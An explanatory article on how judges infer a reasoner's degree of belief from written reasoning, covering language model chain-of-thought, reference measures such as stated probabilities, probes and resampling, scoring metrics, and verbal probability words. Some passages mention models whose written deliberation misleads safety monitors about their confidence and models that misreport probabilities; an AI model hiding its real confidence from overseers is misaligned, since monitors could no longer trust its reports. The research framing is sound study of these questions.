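# Inferring how strongly a reasoner believes something from its written reasoning

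## What it means to read a degree of belief from a text

Credence attribution means estimating how probable a person or a machine takes some claim to be. The evidence may be bets, decisions or answers to direct questions, but often it is only a piece of written reasoning, from which the reader has to infer a number. People often do this informally when they read weather forecasts and medical opinions. It became a technical problem once language models, programs that generate text, began to write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and researchers began to use other language models to read those passages.

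A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an academic who is sure of being alive, fairly confident of staying alive until the next conference talk, and less confident that the talk will go well. Saying only that someone believes or disbelieves a claim misses such differences. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, describes a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her brake pedal will stop her car. She bets her life on the brakes several times a day but would not bet it on fusion. If she then reads discouraging research on reactor design, she may still believe in fusion, but less firmly. Reasoning often changes a credence in this way without changing the answer.

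The *reasoner* is the person or model that holds the credence. Its *trace* is the text in which it works towards an answer, such as a forecaster's written rationale or a model's chain of thought (the step-by-step text it generates before its final answer). The *judge* is the person or model that reads the trace, and the *attribution* is the judge's estimate of the reasoner's credence.

With a language model, "the reasoner" has to mean one particular run, because two runs of the same model can end with different credences. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason several times about the same case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers was due to which piece of reasoning came before them. A trace is therefore evidence about the run that produced it.

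A reasoning trace may also show how firmly a reasoner holds a conclusion even if it misdescribes how the reasoner reached it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines what an outside observer can justifiably infer from a trace about a model's abilities and inner computation. It warns that if correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, the reasoning is poor evidence of how the model reached them. Someone judging credence can accept this warning, because they need not assume that the trace describes how the model reached its answer.

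It is an open question whether language models have credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views of what a credence is. Mentalists think it is a real mental state that, together with desires, causes behaviour, while behaviourists think it is a construct that an observer derives from a pattern of choices. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean the mentalist kind, that it is plausible that models have such states, and that the evidence for them is inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder set aside the question of what credences are and test whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's outputs, predicts its other outputs in kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For highly capable models, the predictions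 put the remaining outputs in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, but they did much worse for weaker models. This is enough to start attributing credences, at least to capable models, because the number is worth estimating whether or not it describes a real mental state.

### Five quantities in one example

Suppose a town has closed its bridge for repairs, and the claim is that the bridge will reopen by June. The reasoner starts at 0.50, calling the question a coin toss in its trace. It then notes that the contractor finished the new deck early and that only a load test remains, and it ends at four chances in five, or 0.80. The judge knows the town's record of late repairs and gave the claim 0.30 before reading the trace. It finds the reasoner's arguments persuasive and raises its own estimate to about 0.63, which is still below 0.80 because it started lower. If someone then asks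 the judge how strongly the reasoner believes that the bridge will reopen by June, the right answer is 0.80.

| Quantity | Value in the bridge example |
|---|---|
| The reasoner's credence | 0.50 at the start, 0.80 at the end |
| The number the reasoner states | 0.80 if it reports frankly; perhaps 0.90 if it wants to sound firm |
| The judge's attribution | 0.80 |
| The judge's own opinion | 0.30 before reading, about 0.63 after |
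| The truth | 1 if the bridge reopens by June, 0 if it does not |

All five must concern the same claim, and everyday wording is often too loose to guarantee that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the object of a belief as typically a proposition, a partial specification of the way the world is. "The bridge will reopen by June" could mean that one lane opens or all four, and that this happens before June begins or before it ends. A reasoner may give these versions quite different probabilities, so a judge with the wrong version in mind will misread even a clear trace.

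The stated number is the easiest of the five to mistake for the credence, because it is already a number on the page. But a language model picks its words by weighted random choice, so a model that reports 95% on one run may report 93% or 97% on the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly indicate a model's credence. They find something similar plausible for people, who tend to name a figure close to what they believe. Reported numbers can also contradict each other. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding by Freedman and Toni that the credences models report break basic axioms of probability. For example, a model would break them if it gave 0.80 to the bridge reopening by June and 0.30 to it staying shut, and no single probability could match both reports.

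Some evidence suggests that models also hold information which their stated numbers leave out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated in strategic games with those recovered by probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. The probes' results were more accurate in all but one comparison. This does not prove that the probes found the models' credences, because a network can contain information that doesn't guide what it does, but it is a reason not to rely on the stated number alone. How much this matters depends on the model. When Smolin and Wilder compared one stated probability with all the other outputs together, the single number kept over 90% of the predictive power for the best models and considerably less for weak ones. Those models were answering a plain question and had no obvious motive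 to misstate the number, which a judge cannot always assume.

A different error occurs when the judge reports their own opinion as the reasoner's. After reading a good argument that the bridge will reopen, the judge has their own estimate of 0.63, which comes to mind more readily than the reasoner's 0.80. Reporting 0.63 as the reasoner's belief is wrong by 0.17. It also makes the reasoner seem to have moved by only 0.13 over the trace, when the actual change was 0.30.

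Whether the reasoner's belief turns out to be true has no bearing on whether the attribution was right. If the load test fails and the bridge stays shut all summer, the reasoner's 0.80 looks poor as a forecast, but the judge's 0.80 is still correct as a reading of the reasoner. Experiments can blur this distinction. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) gave the chains of thought of a DeepSeek model to a separate reader, GPT-4o-mini, which tried to predict the model's final answer and confidence. With long traces, the reader's scores picked out wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (0.841 against 0.851, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But these figures measure how well the scores match the truth, so a reader could do well just by noticing which answers looked mistaken, without inferring DeepSeek's confidence at all. The correlation between the reader's scores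 and DeepSeek's stated confidence is a more relevant measure of attribution. It was 0.57, which shows a real connection, but a looser one than the nearly equal scores suggest.

### Attribution as inference from evidence

The judge never observes the credence, only the text, so it has to reason from effect to cause. Write $c$ for a candidate credence and $T$ for the trace. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(c \mid T) \propto P(T \mid c) \times P(c).$$

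On the right, $P(c)$ is how probable the judge thought it was, before reading, that this reasoner holds credence $c$, and $P(T \mid c)$ is how likely a reasoner with that credence would be to write this text. The judge multiplies the two for every candidate credence and rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is a probability distribution over credences, and the attribution is some summary of it, such as the average. $P(c)$ describes what the judge expects the reasoner to think about the bridge, which can differ from the judge's own credence of 0.30. For example, a judge who is pessimistic about the repairs may know that the reasoner is an optimist.

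To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a trace contains no figures and ends with the words "it will probably reopen by June". The judge considers three credences, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, and finds them equally plausible beforehand. It assumes that an ordinary writer with these credences would produce this text with probability 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives the credences weights of one third, one half and one sixth, and their weighted average is 0.76. The text therefore favours 0.80 but is compatible with all three. If the judge then learns that the writer is a cautious engineer who says "probably" even when nearly sure, the three likelihoods might become 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. The average would then rise to 0.88, even though the text is the same.

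Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you’re probably going to say*, show why the writer matters by imagining three speakers. From the first, "probably" suggests a probability between 60 and 90%, and from the second, who sets stricter limits for each word, between 75 and 95%. The third shares the second speaker's limits but avoids the phrase "almost certainly", so this speaker's "probably" covers everything from 75 to 100%. Even a personal dictionary of probability words would miss that last difference, so the judge also has to know which other words the writer might have chosen. In their experiments, listeners picked up such habits after brief exposure to a cautious or a confident speaker, changing both what they expected that speaker to say and how they understood it.

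A reader can infer a writer's credence from a text that doesn't state it. Sbardolini (2021), in *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty*, analyses "it might be raining" on the standard view that the sentence is true if rain is compatible with what the speaker knows. That condition doesn't specify a degree of confidence, but the listener reasonably concludes that the speaker leans towards rain and is unsure, because someone in a different state of mind would have chosen another sentence. The listener's other knowledge also affects the inference. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common.

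Reading the text is useless if the reasoner would have written much the same text at 0.55 as at 0.95. In the formula, $P(T \mid c)$ is then the same for both, and the judge ends with whatever it assumed at the start. Language models sometimes come close to this. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 answering a multiple-choice question about the phrase "New World Order". A probe found over 90% confidence in one option before the reasoning had begun, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, with no change in the probe's reading. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions, and the step-by-step reasoning stayed highly similar across the pairs. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o reliably changed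 its reasoning along with its answer.

Boppana and colleagues trace the problem to the purpose of the text. Readers normally assume that a writer is cooperative and tells them what they need to know. Developers train reasoning models mainly to reach correct final answers, which gives a model little reason to mention early on that it has already settled on one. The text still carries some information about confidence. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 4.5% of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's less confident traces and 2.0% in those where the probe was highly confident throughout. In the formula's terms, such a step is a little over twice as likely from an unsure model as from a sure one, so a judge who knows the ratio can treat it as modest evidence that the model is unsure.

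Smolin and Wilder carry out the whole inference with fitted numbers. They put sixteen questions about each case to a model, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, and treated the credence $z$ as a hidden variable. A stated probability scatters around $z$. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance of a yes rises with $z$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

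where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. They estimated $\alpha_j$, $\beta_j$ and the prior over $z$ from one set of cases, then ran the model backwards on new cases to infer $z$ from the answers. Their fitted curves do the job of $P(T \mid c)$. A judge who reads free prose has no such curves for every sentence a reasoner might write, and fills the gap with general knowledge of how people and models express themselves. Most of the difficulty of attribution lies in that substitution.

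### Who needs attributions

Some researchers want to know whether reasoning changes a model's beliefs. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a judge model score a reasoner's belief from 0 to 1 at the beginning and end of its output, then checked whether the first score predicted the direction of the change. A rational reasoner's first score should not predict this, because a reasoner that can foresee a change in its belief should already have made it. But the models tended to move further towards whatever they had favoured at the start. Each data point is a belief that the judge attributed to the reasoner, so the finding depends on the judge's accuracy. Several judge models gave consistent results, which rules out the quirks of any one judge, but the judges could still share a bias. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also tracks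 how beliefs change during reasoning, but without an outside judge. It cuts a trace into pieces and, after each piece, asks the model what it believes about its opponent and whether it will cooperate.

People who monitor models for safety need to estimate a model's beliefs to detect deception, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model believed otherwise. They would also like to know when a model has settled on a course of action, but its written reasoning can mislead them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied nine models on seven benchmarks and found that models often commit internally to an answer at a different point from where it appears in the text. Most often, the written deliberation continued after the model had committed. A monitor who mistook this later deliberation for real doubt would underestimate the model's confidence in its answer.

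The oldest use of reading a degree of belief from a text is to score forecasts made in words. Suppose an analyst wrote in January that a bridge "will probably reopen by June", and it did. If the score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the scorer must first assign a number to "probably". Reading it as 0.60 gives a penalty of 0.16, while reading it as 0.90 gives 0.01, a sixteenfold difference. Both readings fall within the range that Schuster and Degen give their first speaker.

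## Choosing what to score an attribution against

When a judge attributes a credence of 0.80 to a reasoner, anyone checking the attribution needs another number to compare it with. This is the *reference credence*, a measure of the reasoner's credence that does not depend on the judge. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so the reference has to come from something else about the reasoner. Each of the five main candidates measures something slightly different.

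| Reference credence | Question it answers in the bridge example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | What number does the reasoner give when asked how likely the reopening is? | One extra question |
| Forced answer | If the model had to answer now, how much probability would "yes" get? | One short run, with access to the model's output probabilities |
| Resampling frequency | What share of fresh continuations of the trace end in "yes"? | Dozens of continuations for each point in the trace |
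| Probe reading | How strongly do the model's activations point to a final "yes"? | The model's weights, and many traces to train the probe on |
| Bets and other choices | At what odds will the reasoner bet on the reopening? | Several separate decisions about each claim |

Only stated probabilities and choices are practical for human reasoners. A researcher can cut a model's trace at any point and have the model finish it fifty times, but can't return a human forecaster to an earlier point in their reasoning to do the same.

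### Stated probabilities

The simplest reference is a confidence rating that the reasoner gives and the judge doesn't see. If the reasoner gives it along with the answer, someone has to delete it, and every sentence that repeats it, from the judge's copy. Asking for it separately avoids this. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a follow-up question that the model answers with a whole number from 0 to 100 and no reasoning. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead describes having the model choose from ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), so the result is precise only to a tenth.

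The follow-up question should come directly after the trace, with the trace still in the model's input, because otherwise the number comes from a different run. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. They also avoided asking for a number during the reasoning, so the text did not simply state the later answer.

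Both of these prompts ask how likely the model's *answer* is to be correct, which is not always its credence in the claim. If a model answers that the bridge will stay shut and is 80% confident in that answer, its credence that the bridge will reopen is 0.20. Asking about "your answer" can also inflate the reported confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that a model was more confident in an answer it had given than in the same answer attributed to the user. It is safer to ask how likely the claim itself is to be true.

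The format of the request matters too. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates instead of one. On problems where Bayes' rule gives the right probability, asking them to attach a weight to each estimate raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging the same five estimates with or without those weights made a difference of only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights had changed the estimates themselves.

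Small models may use very little of the confidence scale. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems and found that their stated confidence collapsed to two values. Error rates were about the same at both. Two values cannot capture fine differences in belief, so it is worth plotting the stated numbers before scoring a judge against them.

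### Forced answers

A forced answer shows what the model would conclude if its reasoning stopped at a given point. Boppana and colleagues cut a trace at a paragraph break, added a prompt for the final answer and read the model's raw scores for the options A to D. They converted these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Repeating this at each paragraph break shows how the probabilities change over the whole trace, and each point takes only a few steps of computation. However, many developers of commercial models do not provide access to these scores.

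The interruption can distort the result, because the model would not have written the added prompt itself. Boppana and colleagues found that, in the smaller models they tested, forced answers predicted the eventual answer less well than probes did. They suggest that the unnatural prompt may be a reason.

A deeper difficulty is that a model assigns probabilities to words, while a credence concerns a claim. Keeling and Street illustrate this with the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" One could equate the credence with the probability of "Yes", but "sure" and "absolutely" mean the same thing. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words still leaves some probability on irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no do not sum to 1. Dividing each total by their sum fixes this but discards "probably" and "unsure", which are legitimate answers. Keeling and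 Street see no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. Even if there were a way, rewording the question would change the probabilities.

A multiple-choice format avoids much of this. Boppana and colleagues count only the probabilities of the four answer letters, as does *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026). But the result is still the probability that the model answers with a given letter. A model whose confidence in option B is 80% may put nearly all its probability on "B", since B is its best answer.

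### Resampling frequencies

Resampling lets the reasoning run on to its end. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split the traces of small models on mathematics problems into steps and generated 50 fresh continuations from each step. For a partial trace $s$, the resampling frequency is

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations and $r_i$ is 1 if continuation $i$ ends in the same answer as the original trace, and 0 otherwise. In one geometry problem, the model wrote at one step that it might have made an error in the setup, and the frequency did not move. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the frequency rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues also use a version in which $r_i$ is 1 if the answer is *correct*. That version measures the model's chance of success and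 is the wrong one for scoring an attribution.

The method takes a lot of compute. At 50 continuations per step, a 300-step trace needs 15,000. Du and colleagues left out the longest traces for this reason, and Boppana and colleagues consider thorough resampling prohibitive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Repeating the whole question a few times takes less compute. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses three repeats per question and counts how many match the original answer, so the only possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The score also gives no information about a particular trace, because each repeat starts over.

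The main problem with the frequency is that it predicts the model's answer and can differ from the model's confidence that the answer is true. Suppose every continuation of the bridge trace ends with a credence of 0.80. Asked for a yes or no, the model answers yes every time, so the frequency is 1.00, as it would be if every continuation ended at 0.55. If instead half the continuations end at 0.95 and half at 0.40, the frequency of "yes" is 0.50, but the average final credence is 0.675. A rational reasoner's present credence equals the average of its possible future credences (the martingale property), so 0.675 is the better reference. Asking for a probability at the end of each continuation and averaging the answers gives this reference.

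Experiments with imaginary coins show the same separation. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that a model told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 will correctly state 0.7 when asked, but will not sample its own flips with that probability. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that a model was far better at recognising which coin had produced a set of flips than at producing such flips itself. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), changing the order of a list changed which items models tended to pick when told to choose at random. A model reasoning about a bridge has not been asked to behave randomly, but these experiments still show that a model can state the right probability without its answers following it. The effect of list order is also a good reason to shuffle the options when resampling.

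The frequency also depends on a setting that the researcher chooses. Language models turn a raw score $x_k$ for each possible next word into a probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If a model gives a one-word "yes" 80% of the time at $T = 1$, and otherwise "no", it will say yes about 94% of the time at $T = 0.5$ and 67% at $T = 2$. Nothing about the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all possible words instead of only the likeliest. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequencies should reveal a credence.

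### Probe readings

A probe can track which answer a model favors without interrupting its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict the model's final answer from the activations of partial traces of varying length. Simple probes that used one word's activation did little better than chance. The successful version learned which parts of the trace to weight more heavily, and it produced a probability for each option at every point. Once trained, such a probe takes little compute to run, but building one requires access to the model's internals.

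The label determines what the reading means. A reading of 0.90 for option B means that activations like these usually precede a final answer of B, so it is a forecast of the answer, like a resampling frequency. If the model favours A for most of the trace and then switches to B, even the early passages are labelled B in the training data.

A probe can do well at the task it was trained on and still be poor at predicting a related outcome. Goel and colleagues planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. In all five model variants, a probe scored a corrupted problem above a clean one more than 98% of the time, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer.

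### Bets and other choices

Choices can reveal a credence without anyone asking for a number. Suppose a bet gains $r$ points if the bridge reopens by June and loses one point if it does not. A reasoner with credence $p$ who simply wants the highest expected score should accept when

$$p\,r - (1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

If a reasoner accepts one bet and refuses another, its credence therefore lies between the two bets' thresholds. Smolin and Wilder used values of $r$ from 2 to 19, which give thresholds from 0.33 down to 0.05. These suit a question such as whether to screen a patient for disease, but a reasoner at 0.55 and one at 0.95 would both accept all of those bets. Separating them requires less generous odds. For example, a bet that gains a quarter of a point for each point at risk has a threshold of 0.80, so only the second reasoner would accept it.

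A refusal can come from caution as well as doubt. Smolin and Wilder gave models equivalent decisions framed as bets, as probability thresholds and as penalties for different errors. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was framed as a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this effect. Experimenters often pay human participants according to their answers and assume that they want more money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that a comparable assumption about a language model is hard to justify.

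Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities without assuming how the model weighs the possible outcomes. They ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither influences the other. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of having a disease. If it treats only some of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions contained information that the stated 30% left out. Decisions should also shift steadily as the stated probability rises, which rules out a model that acts at random. They found that models' decisions contained extra information about the diagnosis, but only a little in the strongest models.

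A reasoner's choices are more useful for checking a stated probability than for replacing it, because one choice gives only a range for the probability, and narrowing that range takes many more choices. Choices are most useful when there is reason to distrust the stated probability, since a reasoner that misreports its probability may still act on the real one.

### Whether there is a credence to measure

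All five methods could produce tidy numbers even if language models had no credences. Keeling and Street's view that scientists mean such attributions literally rests on ruling out two other readings. Calling a model 75% confident could be shorthand for the probability of the next word, but scientists also attribute confidence in ordinary facts, such as who directed a film. It could also be shorthand for a useful number that engineers can extract, with no mental state behind it. Keeling and Street reject this reading because many of these scientists say they want *honest* models, and a model could give well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person. (A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true.)

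Whether attributions of confidence to models could be true depends on whether credences best explain what models do. For example, a model may be able to navigate a simulated space by text commands and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, which suggests that the model represents something about truth. Keeling and Street reply that a state other than belief could carry this information, and that even a belief-like state need not come in degrees. Since every available technique could also fail to track credences that do exist, they see a distinct possibility that such attributions are generally false.

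That was in 2024, and the case for credences is stronger now. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025), which Keeling and Street wrote with two co-authors, defends the modest view that it is reasonable to attribute mental states to models as long as the attribution does not assume too much about their nature. Smolin and Wilder's inferred number also predicted the most capable models' decisions in subject areas and formats not used to fit the equations. It is no longer plausible that the probabilities such models state are unconnected to anything else they do.

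Another reply is that expressed belief is enough for many purposes. In decision theory, a "belief" is often just the probability distribution that someone reports or acts on. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2026) imagines a speaker whose audience rejects the word "beliefs" for language models and then every substitute, even "pseudo-probability vectors". The speaker points out that the beliefs people report also depend on how researchers ask, may break the rules of probability and do not always explain their decisions. If a credence had to stay the same however it was measured, people might not have credences either.

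Scoring a judge against the probability a model states when asked is right for most tests, because anyone can check whether the judge recovered that number. It fails for deception, because the stated probability may not be what the model believes, and a judge would score well by reproducing a dishonest answer.

### How much the choice of measure matters

Two reasonable measurements of the same answer can differ widely. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed, changed only the text before the answer, and measured the answer's *token score*, an average of the probabilities the model gives to the pieces of text that make up the answer. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. If someone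 used these scores as reference credences, a judge who attributed 0.70 to the average answer would be off by 0.55 against the first score and 0.03 against the second.

Changing the prompt also changed which answers the token score ranked as more certain. The chance that it scored a right answer above a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The same figure for stated confidence was 0.702, so stated confidence did better than the token score with one prompt and worse with the other. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt change reversed which measure did better, by more than chance would explain.

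Kim and Kang found a similar pattern with *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The two measures' scores differed by an average of 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the prompt changed that difference by 0.287. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt, even when they did not mention confidence.

Stated confidence also varied with wording. When Kim and Kang gave models a correct answer, the models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher on average if the answer used the dataset's preferred name rather than another accepted one. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the main effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion. None reasoned before answering, so the size of the effect after a long reasoning trace is unknown.

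For most tests of a judge, the best reference is the probability the reasoner states for the exact claim when asked right after the trace, averaged over several requests. It is easy to collect, works for people as well as models, and predicts behaviour well in capable models. The researcher should publish the full prompt and compare the stated probabilities with the reasoner's choices on at least some of the claims. For weaker models, a credence inferred from many answers, as in Smolin and Wilder's method, is safer. A resampling frequency is the right reference when the goal is to predict the model's final answer.

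### Scoring the judge

With a reference credence $c_i$ and an attribution $a_i$ for each of $n$ traces, the most direct score is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between them. The *signed error* keeps the direction, so it is positive when the judge reads too much confidence into the traces:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i - c_i|, \qquad \text{signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - c_i).$$

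Signed error is best reported with mean absolute error, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed figure. A judge who is 0.20 too high on half the traces and 0.20 too low on the rest has a signed error of zero and a mean absolute error of 0.20.

*Correlation* measures whether attributions rise and fall with the references. It is 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, even if the attributions don't equal the references. The following invented results illustrate the problem.

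| Reference credence | Attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The correlation is perfect, but every attribution is too high, with a mean absolute error of 0.10. Each attribution equals 0.475 plus half the reference, so a change in the reference changes the attribution by only half as much. The judge's attributions can be used as they are to rank traces by confidence, but determining whether a reasoner's confidence is nearer to 0.55 or 0.75 requires first estimating this linear relationship from other traces and correcting for it.

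Many studies also report the *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that in the table the answers with references of 0.55 and 0.75 were wrong and the other three were right. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, whether the scores are the attributions or the reference credences. The ROC-AUC is therefore 0.83 for both, and it does not reveal the judge's upward errors.

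A judge can also get a high ROC-AUC just by spotting wrong answers, as with GPT-4o-mini's reading of DeepSeek's traces. A judge who reproduced these five credences exactly would score 0.83, while one who already knew the answers could score 1.00. ROC-AUC is useful for deciding which answers to trust, but a test of attribution needs to measure the judge's error and correlation against a reference credence.

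### Two baselines

Whether an error of 0.10 is small depends on how well someone could do without reading the trace. One necessary baseline is to guess the same number for every trace. For the five references in the table, guessing 0.75 every time gives a mean absolute error of 0.12, hardly worse than the judge's 0.10. If a model's stated confidence is 0.95 on eight questions out of ten and 0.60 on the other two, always guessing 0.95 gives an error of 0.07. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher should choose the constant from a separate set of traces. The median is the natural choice because it minimises the mean absolute error.

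The other necessary baseline is a judge that sees the question but not the trace. It should be the same model or person, with the same instructions, and it should estimate what the reasoner believes, not what is true. Reasoners tend to be confident on easy questions, and a judge can often recognise an easy question without the trace. Suppose that, for the five claims in the table, a judge without the traces guesses 0.70, 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90. Its mean absolute error is 0.07, which is better than the 0.10 of the judge who read the traces. Correlation alone would not show this, because the judge who read the traces has a perfect correlation. The improvement over the question-only judge is the best simple measure of how much the judge learned from the trace.

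Noise in the reference also limits how well a judge can score. Du and colleagues compare their judges with a noise ceiling, the best score that the uncertainty in their own estimates allows. With 50 continuations and a true frequency of 0.50, the measured frequency is typically off by about 0.06, so a judge who named the true frequency every time would still appear to be wrong by that much.

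## Turning hedges and probability words into numbers

Writers usually express a credence in words such as "likely", "probably" or "I doubt" rather than as a number, so the judge has to decide what probability each expression stands for.

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. The board had agreed on the wording without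 agreeing on a probability, so no reader could have recovered a shared credence from it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meanings of probability phrases. Their first version had eleven phrases, but they decided that the evidence behind intelligence estimates could not support such fine distinctions and cut it to five.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
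| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent treated "likely" and "we believe" as synonyms of "probable", and "we doubt" as a synonym of "probably not". He wanted to reserve "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but that the analyst could not assign odds to. Under that rule, a judge can infer almost nothing from "possible" about how strongly the writer believes something.

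Kent meant his table to reduce disagreement about what probability words mean, but many of his colleagues laughed at it or objected to it, and he gave up on an official vocabulary. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

### What readers take the words to mean

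Psychologists later measured these meanings one person at a time. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) described a word's meaning with a *membership function*, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the word does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits completely). For example, one person's "likely" might fit 0.75 completely, 0.60 and 0.90 partly, and 0.40 not at all. This describes a vague word better than a single number does. For language models, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) similarly uses a distribution over probabilities to represent the confidence a phrase expresses.

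Readers differ widely in the probability they attach to the same word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the writer had in mind. The average best estimate for "likely" was 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. For "unlikely", the average was 29%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Readers generally agreed less about negative words than positive ones.

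Official definitions only partly helped readers interpret probability words as intended. The US intelligence standard, for example, defines "likely" as 55 to 80%. Among readers who saw no definitions, 59% of best estimates fell within the standard's range for the phrase. When the range appeared in brackets next to the phrase, 82% did.

Averages also change from one setting to another. Budescu, Broomell and Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, began a series of experiments with sentences from climate reports. Wintle and colleagues cite one in which "likely" averaged 54% and "unlikely" 44%, a gap of only 10 points, compared with 44 points in the intelligence sentences. A judge who applied the averages from one kind of text to the other would make large errors.

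Part of the spread comes from differences between people, and part from one person reading the same word differently on different occasions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which conclude that individuals are fairly consistent but differ a lot from each other. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Other studies dispute this consistency, since a person's reading can depend on the context. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters varied as much as other people when the context changed, even though forecasters learn to link particular phrases with particular numbers. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski found very slightly higher estimates for phrases that came later in a randomly ordered quiz.

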